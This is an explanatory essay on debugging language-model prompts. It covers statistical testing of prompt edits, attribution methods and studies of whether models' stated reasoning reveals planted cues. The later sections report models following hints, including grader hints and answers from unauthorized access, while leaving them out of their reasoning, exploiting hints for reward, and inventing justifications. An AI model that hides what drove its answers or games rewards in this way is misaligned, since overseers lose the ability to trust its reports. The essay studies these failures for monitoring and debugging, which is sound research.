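Suppose the bot answers in English in 8 of 20 runs with the English example and in 4 of 20 without it. The developer has learned very little about whether the example matters, even though failures halved. Fisher's exact test calculates how often a difference at least this large would occur if the example made no difference. If the 12 failures were distributed at random among the 40 runs, the version with the example would get 8 or more of them about 15% of the time, and so would the version without it. The two-sided p-value is therefore about 0.30.

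To plan a better test, the developer chooses a difference worth detecting and a power, which is the chance of detecting it if it is real. For true failure rates p₁ and p₂ with average p̄, a power of 80% and the usual 5% threshold for significance, the number of runs for each version is approximately

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.4 and p₂ = 0.2, this gives 82 runs per version, or about 91 for Fisher's exact test, which is more conservative. With 20 runs per version, the chance of detecting the difference is about 28%.

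| Failure rate before the edit | Failure rate after | Runs per version |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5% | 22 |
| 40% | 20% | 82 |
| 40% | 30% | 356 |
| 10% | 5% | 435 |

Confirming that an edit nearly eliminates a common failure takes few runs. It takes many more if the failure is rare or the edit helps only a little. Even if the new version doesn't fail once in 20 runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%.

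Testing many possible causes raises the same problem as the dead salmon study. If a prompt has ten parts and none of them matters, ten separate tests at the 5% threshold have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Dividing the threshold by ten fixes this but raises the number of runs needed from 82 to about 139. Another approach takes fewer runs: screen all ten parts with a few runs each, pick the one with the largest effect, and test it again with new runs. The screening runs can't be reused in the second test, because that part's effect may have been the largest by luck.

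All these figures are for one customer message. A hundred runs of it give a good estimate of how the bot handles that message, but no evidence about how it handles others. The developer could instead run 50 different messages from French customers, a few times each with each version of the prompt. They should then compare the versions message by message, since repeated runs of one message tend to fail together.

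### Sensitivity to wording and format

Deleting a sentence can also have a real effect that has little to do with the sentence's meaning. Older models were notorious for this. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes a 2024 result from Sclar and colleagues, in which changes to spacing, separators and capital letters changed accuracy by up to 76 percentage points on some models. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a gap of 45 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, with 9.38% accuracy on the worst.

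Newer studies find smaller effects, but these vary a lot between models. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) changed the surface wording, ordering, examples and framing of prompts for ten models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. On a test of whether film reviews are positive or negative, the gap between best and worst accuracy was 8.4 points for Phi-4-mini and 50 points for Mistral-7B, a model about twice as large. Larger models weren't consistently less sensitive to prompt changes. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) tried five wordings of a system prompt on a small Qwen model trained for mathematics and found only modest changes in accuracy.

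Stronger models still have the problem in some form. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) trained a model to reword factual questions so that another model would get them wrong, and checked that the meaning stayed the same. The rewordings also caused errors in larger models, including GPT-5. More capable models usually made fewer errors on any single rewording, but they still failed on some questions when the worst result from several rewordings was counted. The rewordings were deliberately difficult, so these results are weak evidence of how often an ordinary customer's phrasing would cause an error.

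Some apparent sensitivity to format comes from the software that reads the reply. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) collected 140,000 replies from four models on seven tasks, with five ways of specifying the output format. Differences in accuracy depended strongly on whether a program could extract the answer from the reply. A developer whose accuracy falls after an edit should look at some raw replies first, because the answers may be correct but in a form the parser doesn't recognize.

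Running the same prompt repeatedly doesn't reveal how sensitive the output is to wording. *When Stability Fails* (2026) asked models to pick the top 20 genes from the same experimental data, using two prompts with similar meanings. For some models, the two lists had very few genes in common, even though each prompt gave nearly the same list every time. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026) found a similar pattern in systems that decide whether to look up documents before they answer. With Llama-3.1-8B and QwQ-32B at a temperature of 0.7, accuracy hardly changed over three runs but dropped consistently on reworded queries. These accuracies are averages over whole datasets, which cancel out most of the random variation, so results for an individual query may vary more from run to run.

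This suggests an extra control for the lamp bot. Besides deleting the suspect instruction, the developer can reword it in three or four ways that keep its meaning. If the failure rate changes as much under the rewordings as under the deletion, the instruction's content probably isn't what matters. That result would also suggest that the prompt is fragile and that the next seemingly harmless edit may bring the failure back.

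### Deletion and insertion tests of attribution scores

Researchers use the same operation to test attribution scores. In a deletion test, they rank the parts of the prompt by score, mask the highest-ranked parts first, and after each step compute the probability of the original completion. If the ranking is faithful, the probability should fall quickly. With F₀ for the log-probability under the full prompt, F_k after k steps and F_end when everything under test is masked, the normalized score is

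s_k = (F_k − F_end) / (F₀ − F_end)

This curve starts at 1 and ends at 0. RISE, a common summary, is the area under the curve, and lower is better. Suppose a prompt has four parts. If masking them in one order gives values of 1, 0.3, 0.1, 0.05 and 0, the area is about 0.24. If a second order gives 1, 0.95, 0.9, 0.7 and 0, the area is about 0.76, because the most important part was masked last. A related measure, MAS, also checks whether the sizes of the attribution scores match the sizes of the drops.

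An insertion test starts with everything masked and restores the highest-ranked parts first. If the ranking is good, the completion's probability should recover quickly. Insertion and deletion tests can disagree about the same prompt. Either of two instructions is enough to keep postage out of the lamp bot's replies, so restoring one brings the behavior back, but deleting only one has no effect. When a behavior requires both instructions, deleting either one stops it, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back.

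Both tests usually rescore the old completion, which doesn't show what the model would write now. For the lamp bot, deleting the instruction to begin with yes or no made the wrong "Yes" less likely, and removing the customer's "I assume" reduced its probability equally, so a deletion test of that first token rates the two edits the same. But many new replies will make the same mistake without the instruction, perhaps by opening with "You can send it back", while most will open with "No" if "I assume" is removed instead.

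Rescoring can also understate the effect of an edit, because it scores each later word given the earlier words of the old reply. A new reply that began with "No" might never include "within 30 days".

Rescoring needs no judge to decide whether a new reply is right, involves no random draws, and can detect small effects. This makes it a reasonable way to find candidates for an edit, but the developer has to generate new replies to find out whether the edit works.

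### A copy-paste error in a menu prompt

*Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (Tenney, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google tool that combines salience heatmaps with prompt editing. The developer selects part of a reply, and the tool colors the earlier text by gradient norm or gradient times input, summed over words, sentences or paragraphs. When the developer edits the prompt, the tool generates a new reply and computes a new heatmap for it.

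The main case study concerns a prompt that recommends restaurant dishes. It contains three worked examples, each listing a diner's likes and dislikes, a dish, an analysis and a recommendation. All three diners like sweet food and dislike onions and garlic. Two of the examples recommend a macaron and a sourdough baguette, which is reasonable. In the other, the analysis correctly states that onion soup contains cooked onions, which the diner dislikes, but the recommendation is "You have to try it."

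The developer then tests the prompt on a diner who likes cheese and can't eat eggs, with quiche Lorraine as the dish. The model, a version of Google's Gemma, correctly writes that the quiche contains cheese and eggs, but then recommends, "You might not like it, but it's worth trying." The developer selects this sentence and sees that one of the darkest lines in the heatmap is the analysis of the onion soup. The developer then realizes that the recommendation below that line was probably copied by mistake from the macaron example, corrects it and runs the test again.

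This case shows how a heatmap can help. The prompt isn't long, but people skim text they wrote themselves, and the colors led the developer back to the right example. The heatmap didn't identify the error, though. It highlighted a correct line, and the developer had to read the next one and recognize that it made no sense.

The case is weak evidence that the tool works. It is a story that the tool's developers wrote to show how someone might use it, and it includes no comparison with a developer who only reread the examples. It also ends with the new test and gives no count of failures before and after the correction. Tenney and colleagues acknowledge that most scoring methods of this kind do not causally predict a model's behavior, but write that they can still be a useful guide to what is likely to be important. The evidence would be much stronger with an ablation, in which the developer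 ran the quiche test with the onion soup example faulty, corrected and removed, and counted the bad recommendations each time.

Another of the paper's cases shows why the rerun matters. A model set up an arithmetic problem correctly but got the calculation wrong, and the heatmap was spread evenly over all the earlier answers. The developer guessed that the calculation notes in the prompt were a distraction and removed them. The new heatmap focused much more on the relevant numbers, but the model still got the calculation wrong. A developer who judged the edit by the heatmap alone would have kept it.

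### Influence that passes through generated text

Scores that link the prompt directly to the final answer leave out any influence that passes through the model's reasoning. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, propose CAGE, a method for including that influence.

CAGE starts from any ordinary scoring method and applies it to every generated sentence, scoring both the prompt and the sentences generated so far. It sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest so that the scores for each sentence sum to 1. Then it follows the influence back. Suppose the lamp bot writes one sentence of reasoning, which gets 0.8 of its influence from the customer's "I assume" and 0.2 from the returns policy. The reply gets 0.5 from the reasoning and 0.5 directly from the policy. Counting only direct influence, "I assume" gets nothing. CAGE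 gives it 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and gives the policy 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. If A is the table of direct influences, the table of total influences is

Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix, A² covers influence through one intermediate sentence, A³ through two, and so on.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on two Llama 3 models and two Qwen 3 models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In one test, they inserted the words "Unrelated sentence." between the real sentences of arithmetic word problems. They measured coverage, the fraction of the real sentences that received roughly an equal share of the attribution. CAGE beat the direct scores in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average. With scores from masking sentences on Qwen 3 4B, it raised coverage from 0.19 to 0.44, but more than half of the real sentences still got too much or too little attribution. The measure assumes that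 the model relied equally on every sentence a person would need, which nobody has checked.

CAGE did even better on deletion tests. It had the lower area in all 80 comparisons in the paper's main results, with average improvements of 11% on questions about facts and 16% on arithmetic. These results support counting influence that passes through earlier sentences. But they come from rescoring stored outputs, so they don't show that editing the highest-scoring sentence will improve the answer. In a word problem, the highest-scoring sentences are probably the ones with the numbers needed to solve it, so a developer can't remove them.

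The tests mask sentences by replacing them with end-of-text markers. A prompt with a run of these markers in the middle is unlike anything a customer would send, and the model may react to the markers as well as to the missing words. ReAGent, one of the scoring methods compared, avoids this problem when computing its scores because it asks another language model for natural replacements. With CAGE added, the areas for ReAGent and plain masking differed by at most slightly more than 0.01. The kind of replacement therefore seems to have had little effect on the rankings, but the final test used the markers for both methods.

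Setting negative scores to zero is a more serious limitation for debugging. If an instruction makes a mistake less likely but doesn't prevent it, its score should be negative. CAGE gives it zero, the same score as an instruction that had no effect. According to the paper, keeping the negative scores makes the calculation unstable.

### Masking the tokens behind an error

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) kept the negative scores and applied them to real failures by Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on four benchmarks covering instruction following, software tool use, mathematics and programming. For each failure, the researchers found the first wrong token and looked for an alternative that would have corrected the reply. They then divided the difference between the two tokens' raw scores among the tokens before them, using layer-wise relevance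 propagation, a set of rules for passing a score back through the network layer by layer.

In one case, a user asks for a piece about a trip to Japan in Shakespearean style, without commas. The smallest model writes "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma. The heatmap shows that the word "commas" in the request barely pushes the model toward the alternative, "and". In the 4-billion-parameter model, the same word pushes clearly against the comma. Neglect of relevant words was the most common pattern on all four benchmarks. In a small check on instruction following, 14 of 20 cases showed only this pattern, and 5 more also gave too much weight to irrelevant words.

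To test the scores, Tan and colleagues chose 60 failures at random and masked the highest-scoring tokens one by one until the wrong token was no longer the model's first choice. This worked every time and took an average of 1.7 tokens. With plain gradients, it worked in 96.7% of cases and took an average of 3.7 tokens. They call the percentage of cases in which masking works the "fix rate", and suggest that developers use heatmaps to decide which parts of a prompt to refine.

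"Fix" is too strong a word, because the test stops once the wrong token is no longer the most likely one, whatever replaces it. If the model writes "and" after "halls", it can still write a comma five words later. The prompt may also need the masked tokens. If masking "Shakespearean" prevents the comma, the developer has learned something about the model but can't use it, because the user asked for Shakespeare. And if the usual problem is that the model neglects an instruction, the solution is presumably to make the instruction stronger, which masking other words doesn't test.

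The experiment also lacks a control that masks random tokens. The instruction-following prompts average just 54 tokens, and removing any two content words from a request that short might often change the next token. The paper doesn't specify what replaced the masked tokens, so it is hard to judge how much of the effect came from damage to the prompt. The comparison with plain gradients is more informative because it applies the same test to both methods, and it suggests that relevance propagation finds influential tokens more efficiently.

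Only 17% of the tool-use failures reached this stage, compared with about 20% for instruction following and programming and 41% for mathematics. In tool use and instruction following, the main reason was that for about two thirds of the failures, the researchers couldn't find a single alternative token that led to a correct result. Many realistic mistakes may therefore not be fixable by changing one token.

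Even among the usable cases, a substantial share of the mathematics failures remained unexplained. In one, the model had to continue a calculation of 1.0175 to the 20th power and produced 0 instead of 1 for the digit after 1.4, an error that can't be traced to any word in the prompt. Reading the heatmaps also took some practice. Two researchers who independently labeled the patterns in 18 instruction-following cases agreed on only 39% at first. After discussing the definitions, which a developer working alone can't do, they agreed on 83% of a set of programming cases.

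### Dividing up the effect of a mask

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the effect of masking. It runs the model once with the full prompt and once with all the tokens under study replaced by end-of-text markers, and computes the log-probability of the same stored response both times. It then divides the difference among the tokens, giving positive scores to those that supported the response and negative scores to those that opposed it.

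Ordinary gradients can't do this exactly, because they use the slope at the full prompt. Suppose masking changes a value inside the model from 2 to 0, and the next step squares it, so the result drops from 4 to 0. The slope of the square at 2 is 4, which predicts a drop of 4 × 2 = 8. The line joining the two points has a slope of 2, which gives the correct drop of 2 × 2 = 4. DeltaTrace uses this second kind of slope at every step, working back from the response to the prompt, so the final scores add up to the measured difference.

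On Qwen3-8B, Liang and colleagues compared DeltaTrace with six other methods on 1,243 examples from 13 tasks. DeltaTrace had the lowest deletion area on 10 of the tasks. Its largest improvement over FlashTrace, the next-best method, was on mathematics problems, where its area was 0.232 compared with 0.349 for FlashTrace. FlashTrace did better on all three tasks that required the model to look up several keys in a long text. With eight keys, its area was 0.352 compared with 0.429 for DeltaTrace. On a second model, Qwen3.5-9B, DeltaTrace beat FlashTrace on 9 of the 13 tasks.

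These deletion tests use the same end-of-text markers that define the scores, and the same stored responses. They are a fair test of how well DeltaTrace measures what its scores are defined to measure, but they don't show whether the results would be similar if ordinary text replaced the masked words. Masking everything at once is also a strange baseline, because the model then assigns a probability to a response about documents that are no longer there.

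A separate test avoids some of these problems. For the lookup tasks, the researchers knew which sentences contained the answer, so they measured what share of the relevant tokens were in the top-scoring 10%. With two keys on Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace found 67% and FlashTrace found 46%. With eight keys, they found 14% and 8%, perhaps partly because the relevant sentences took up more of the text. The scores are useful to a developer who wants to know which passage an answer came from. If the answer is wrong, the passage may be outdated or the model may have misread it, and the passage would score high in either case.

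### Replacing a part with its counterpart

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) removes information by swapping in values from a second, similar prompt instead of using blanks. The method ranks components inside a model rather than parts of a prompt, but it deals with both the problem of unnatural inputs and that of choosing how much to remove.

The method needs a set of paired prompts that call for different answers. At each training step it picks a random number k, lets roughly the k highest-ranked components work normally, and gives the others the values they would have on the paired prompt. It then adjusts the scores that rank the components to keep the model's answer as close as possible to the original. Because k varies, training produces a single ranking that should work at every size, with each smaller set of components contained in the larger ones. The training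 objective is therefore a form of insertion test. Arora and colleagues argue that, for this reason, the impossibility theorems of Bilodeau and colleagues don't apply to the method. Bilodeau and colleagues had themselves recommended optimizing directly for the task at hand.

On a public benchmark with four models, the largest of them Llama-3.1-8B, the method averaged 5.6, while the next best entry averaged 1.95. A score of 1 at a given size means that the selected components reproduce the full model's preference for the right answer, but a selection can score above 1 by leaving out components that work against that answer. The average also gives most of its weight to large selections, so the paper adds a measure that rewards small ones. On that measure, the method was first or close behind Integrated Gradients, depending on the type of component.

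This is not yet enough to repair a prompt. The benchmark measures a single next token on simple tasks such as arithmetic and multiple choice, and the ranking shows which components matter over a whole dataset. A developer with one bad reply has no such dataset, and would not know how to use a list of important components to fix the prompt.

Paired prompts are easier for a developer to adopt. To test whether the wording "I assume I can send it back?" affects the answer, the developer can replace it with "Can I send it back?", which a real customer might write. To test the effect of the 30-day limit, they can change it to 45 days. If the bot then answers 45 days, its answer depends on the limit stated in the policy, which deleting the policy couldn't establish.

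## Experiments that plant a cause and check whether the model reports it

Researchers can also test a model's explanations by changing its prompt. If they add something to the prompt and the answer changes, they know at least one thing that affected the answer and can check whether the model's explanation mentions it.

Most of these experiments use multiple-choice questions. The researcher asks the model a question and records the answer, then asks it again with an added cue that points to a different option. If the answer moves to that option, the researcher keeps the case and checks whether the self-explanation mentions the cue, usually with a second model as judge. The reveal rate is the share of kept cases in which the self-explanation mentions the cue.

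Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, give the example of a question about which culture was once known as the temple-mound builders. Without a cue, the model correctly picks the Mississippian. When also told that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B, it switches to B, the Hohokam. One reply finds the Mississippian the best fit but defers to the professor. Another reply is more convincing but unfaithful, because it credits the Hohokam with the mounds and never mentions the professor.

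Answers can also switch by chance. Chua and Evans found that random variation and sensitivity to wording changed 1% to 5% of answers, while their cues typically changed reasoning models' answers on 10% to 30% of questions. With the weaker cues, some of the switched answers they kept may have had nothing to do with the cue, so an explanation that left it out would be correct. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) use a stricter rule. They run the question four times without the cue, and treat the cue as influential only if at most one of those runs gives the answer the cue suggests.

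### Influence and mention

A model could get a perfect reveal rate by repeating the whole prompt in every explanation. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, therefore also count the cases in which the cue made no difference. Suppose a researcher adds a cue to 100 questions, with these invented results:

| | Explanation mentions the cue | Explanation omits the cue | Total |
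|---|---|---|---|
| Cue changed the answer | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Cue did not change the answer | 16 | 64 | 80 |

The reveal rate is 12/20, or 60%, but the model also mentions the cue in 16/80, or 20%, of the cases where it didn't matter. Phi-CCT, the measure Siegel and colleagues propose, is the correlation between influence and mention. With a and b for the counts in the top row and c and d for those in the bottom row,

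Phi-CCT = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

The score here is (768 − 128) / √(20 × 80 × 28 × 72), or about 0.36. It would be 1 if the model mentioned the cue exactly when the cue influenced its output, and about 0 if the mentions were unrelated to that influence, however often the model mentioned the cue. The calculation needs only text, so it works with models that return no log-probabilities.

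Phi-CCT depends on how often the cue changes the answer. If the two mention rates stay at 60% and 20%, the score rises to 0.41 when the cue changes half of the answers and falls to 0.21 when it changes only 5%. This makes scores from studies with different cues hard to compare. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the success rates of the two rows, here 60% and 80%, which gives 0.70, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

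Siegel and colleagues used inserted words as cues. In one case, Qwen2.5-72B read a description of an older man sweeping the ground while someone enters a building, and had to decide whether it implies that the man is outdoors. The model gave "neutral" a probability of 99.8%. After the researchers described the building as "greyish", it gave "entailment" a probability of 93.8% and explained that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, without mentioning the building's color. Across 75 models, the larger and more capable ones generally scored better.

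### Reasoning models compared with earlier ones

Turpin and colleagues introduced the planted-cue design for testing stated reasoning in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). Models such as GPT-3.5 followed cues like a suggested answer but didn't mention them in their reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues instead cut the reasoning off after each sentence and had the model answer from what remained. If the answer stopped changing halfway through, the later sentences had no effect on it.

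Cutting a model's reasoning short shows whether the answer depended on the reasoning, but not whether the reasoning correctly identifies the parts of the prompt that affected the answer. An explanation written after the answer can't have produced it, but could still be right about the cause.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Yanda Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) applied the planted-cue design to reasoning models. The six kinds of cue were an opinion to agree with, a supposed earlier answer by the model, a visual pattern, an answer in the question's metadata, a hint about how the grader works, and an answer from an improper source. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's overall reveal rate was 25% and DeepSeek-R1's was 39%, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Reasoning that left out the cue was longer on average, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Further training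 with rewards for correct answers raised the reveal rate a little before it levelled off. When training taught models to exploit a hint for reward, they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

Chua and Evans compared three reasoning models with models that had no reasoning training. The table gives the models' reveal rates for four of the seven cues.

| Cue | Qwen reasoning model | Gemini reasoning model | DeepSeek-R1 | Best non-reasoning model |
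|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
| A black square beside the correct option in the examples | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
| A long argument for one option | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
| An answer inserted as the model's own | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

The reasoning models did much better on most cues, but every model's reveal rate was near zero when the cue was a user asking "Are you sure?" When the cue was a worked example with a wrong label, which resembles a real prompt error, the reveal rate was 49% for the Gemini reasoning model and 2% for the best of the others. Telling the non-reasoning models to include all relevant factors made no significant difference.

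Training may partly explain the gap. Chua and Evans had GPT-4o rate pairs of replies that gave the same answer, one mentioning the cue and one not. It preferred the reply without the cue between 63% and 71% of the time, depending on the model that wrote them. If the ratings used to train chat models also favor such replies, training will discourage models from mentioning a cue. This evidence is indirect, because GPT-4o stood in for the real raters.

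### Measurements from 2026

Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models with the six kinds of cue. Reveal rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size had little to do with its rate. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice its earlier result. Young attributes the difference to more explicit cues, possible updates to the model, and a judge with a broader definition of acknowledgment.

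The results depend heavily on the judge. Young scored every case twice, once with Claude Sonnet 4 and once with a search for telltale phrases plus a panel of three models for unclear cases.

| Cue | Answers changed | Reveal rate, Claude Sonnet 4 | Reveal rate, phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
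| An answer key in the metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grader's expected answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer from unauthorized access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Claude judged whether the reasoning depended on the cue, while the search matched any phrase like "the professor believes". So the reasoning nearly always mentioned the professor, but often didn't present the opinion as a reason for the answer. The looser standard is useful for debugging because even a passing mention gives a developer something to delete and test.

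However, a developer who sees only the final answer, or a summary that omits the cue, loses most of this evidence. In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of the models' reasoning mentioned the cue, compared with 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) included more recent commercial models. The researchers placed a wrong answer in metadata around difficult science questions that each model could usually answer correctly. All eleven models chose that answer more often with the cue than without it. The researchers measured concealment as the share of questions on which a model followed the cue without mentioning it, minus the share on which it chose the same answer without the cue. Scores ranged from 0.03 for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron 3 to 0.38 for GPT-5.5.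 OpenAI returns only a summary of GPT-5.5's reasoning, so some mentions of the cue may have been lost in the summary. GPT-5.5 also predates the GPT-6 models, and results have varied too much between models to assume that its score applies to them.

### Cues that need no reasoning

Some researchers think low reveal rates make stated reasoning look worse than it is. If a model can act on a cue without working anything out, it doesn't need to mention the cue in its reasoning. Emmons and colleagues made this argument in 2025 with experiments on Gemini models, and Dhoot and colleagues tested it more widely. They gave the model a rule for computing the wrong answer instead of the answer itself, such as (X + D) mod 4, where A counts as 0, B as 1 and so on. If X is 23 and D is 3, the result is 2, which stands for option C.

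For most models, the rate of following the cue without mentioning it then fell almost to the baseline. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of the complex cues, but it nearly always wrote out the calculation. The experiment can't show whether the other models were unable to work out the cue or were less inclined to follow it once they had to reason about it. Models also tended to write out the calculation even when they didn't need to, so necessity doesn't fully explain why they wrote it out.

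The argument is convincing for monitoring complicated behavior, but many prompt defects are simple. The customer's "I assume" could make the lamp bot more likely to answer "Yes" without any reasoning about the phrase. The bot has to combine two rules to accept an outlet lamp from anyone with an order number, so that step is more likely to appear in its reasoning. If it doesn't appear, the developer has some evidence against this cause, but the absence of "I assume" is hardly evidence that the phrase had no effect.

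### Omitted causes and invented reasons

Every explanation leaves things out, sometimes harmlessly. The lamp bot gave true reasons for its yes and left out only the customer's "I assume". Inventing a rule to justify the answer is worse, because it leads a developer to edit the wrong thing, while an omission may only make them miss a possible cause. The reveal rate counts both as failures.

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, found models inventing reasons in prompts with no planted cue. They asked models pairs of questions with opposite answers, such as whether the Ajay River is south of the Salar de Arizaro and whether the Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River. The river is in India and the salt flat is in Argentina. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 runs, reasoning correctly from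 the hemispheres, but it also answered no to the second in 126 of 200. In the paper's example, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

The researchers built 4,834 such pairs and sampled ten replies to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, its answers to similar questions generally leaned toward yes or no, and its errors went the same way. By this definition, 13.49% of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, 7.42% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small reasoning budget.

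These percentages are much lower than the failure rates in planted-cue studies, but the denominators differ. Planted-cue studies count only the cases where a known cause changed the answer, while Arcuschin and colleagues divide by all pairs, including those where nothing went wrong.

Changing the order of a question might also change which facts the model recalls, and its reasoning could then accurately reflect how it used the wrong facts. In about half of the unfaithful pairs, the only visible pattern was a change in the facts the model gave, such as different release dates for the same film. Across the models with enough cases, a median of 18% of unfaithful pairs kept the same facts and changed only the argument, which faulty recall can't explain. The researchers estimate that about 2% of their pairs are still ambiguous after filtering. This matters little for GPT-4o-mini's 13% rate, but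 makes the lowest rates hard to interpret.

A developer can use the same reversed-question test. If the lamp bot says yes both to "Can I return this lamp?" and to "Is this lamp excluded from returns?", at least one set of reasons is wrong, and comparing the two may show which rule the bot misapplies. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that stated reasoning is more useful for finding reasons to distrust an answer than for showing that the answer can be trusted.

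### Models as judges

Developers often have a second model judge which of two prompts gives better replies, and they may read its explanations to decide what to change next. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested how much labels affect such judgments. In most of their experiments, the two texts were paraphrases of one summary by the same model, so they differed little in quality. The researchers labeled one as written by a language model and the other as written by an older summarizing program, then swapped the labels or replaced them with meaningless badges.

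When the judges saw false labels first and the true ones afterward, they changed their verdicts in 76% to 85% of cases, though the texts were the same. Explanations could follow the labels even when the verdict didn't change. In such cases, about 43% of Mistral-7B's explanations were worded more like a description of the favored label than like one of the other label. For three of the five judges, the figure was 10% or less.

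Asking the judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding barely helped, with reversals still at 76% to 82%. Making them first quote evidence for each criterion, then score the texts from those locked notes alone, cut reversals to between 5% and 22%. This method also led the judges to correctly declare a tie on most of the near-identical pairs, which may account for much of the stability.

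The study covers five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and gives no confidence intervals. When the verdict stayed the same, the reported average change in the explanation was 0.75 to 0.81, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. This is implausible, because by the paper's formula the embeddings of two explanations of the same comparison would have to point in broadly opposite directions. The reversals don't depend on that measure, and they are reason enough to hide labels such as "old prompt" and "new prompt" from a judge.

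### Asking which part of the prompt mattered

Many developers ask the model which sentence led to its answer. OpenAI, for example, advises having GPT-6 Astra name the file and quote the line that made it stop. Zhou and colleagues ran the closest test of this practice. They told models to end each reply with a line naming the supplied information they had relied on, or "none", and compared that line with the results of removing the information.

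When questions included a user's suggested answer, nine of eleven frontier models named the suggestion in only 1% to 31% of the cases where it had changed the answer. GPT-5 mini named it in 71% of those cases, but also in 65% of the cases where it had made no difference. GPT-5.5 did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.66. It named the suggestion in 55% of the cases where the suggestion had changed the answer and in 23% of the cases where it had not.

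These rates show how much a developer can learn by asking. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 30% chance that a particular sentence caused the error. If GPT-5.5 names the sentence, and the rates for suggestions apply to it, the chance rises to

(0.3 × 0.55) / (0.3 × 0.55 + 0.7 × 0.23) ≈ 51%

If the model doesn't name it, the chance falls to 20%. With GPT-5 mini, the chance is 32% if the model names it and 26% if it doesn't, so the developer learns almost nothing from asking. Asking GPT-5.5 is a reasonable way to decide what to delete first, but the developer still has to delete it to confirm that it was the cause.

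Unlike in this experiment, developers tend to ask after the reply is complete, about a system prompt with dozens of instructions, and often about a failure that no single sentence caused. None of the studies described here had models pick out one faulty instruction from a long list, which is presumably harder than saying whether a single suggestion mattered.

Removing an instruction is also an imperfect test of whether it influenced the answer. Removing just one of the lamp bot's two postage instructions changes nothing, because the other is enough to produce the same answer. If the bot named one of them, Zhou and colleagues' rule would count that as a false attribution, even though the instruction may have influenced the answer. Some of GPT-5 mini's apparent errors could be of this kind, with a suggestion reinforcing an answer the model would have given anyway.

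### Training models to report what changed their answers

Training might teach models to report causes reliably. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) inserted words or opinions into prompts and recorded which insertions changed the model's decision. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many explanations and training favors the rewarded ones. They rewarded an explanation if it mentioned an insertion that had changed the decision, or left out one that hadn't.

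For random words, Phi-CCT rose from near zero to 0.54 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.40 for Qwen3-8B. Simpler training, which taught the models to answer yes or no when asked whether the word had changed their decision, worked about as well on that question. But although these models could detect the word's influence when asked, they still failed to mention the word when they explained their decisions.

The improvement carried over to new datasets better than to new kinds of cue. The best score on datasets left out of training was 0.69, for opinion cues. After training on random words only, Llama scored 0.18 on opinion cues. Qwen showed no such transfer, and training on opinion cues did not transfer to random words. The paper gives identical figures for both kinds of training on opinion cues, including the 0.69, so the random-word results are safer to rely on. The researchers also recorded which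 insertions mattered before training and did not update the record afterward. If training changed the models' decisions, some of the gain may come from decisions shifting to match the old record.

Zhou and colleagues trained only the closing line that names what the model relied on. They took the model's own replies, replaced that line with the correct one according to the removal test, and trained the model on the result. Balanced accuracy on four open-weight models rose from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. It stayed at chance in a control that shuffled the correct lines among the replies, so learning the format alone doesn't explain the gain. Training a model to acknowledge the cue in its reasoning gave a balanced accuracy of 0.74 in the reasoning but 0.50 in the final answer.

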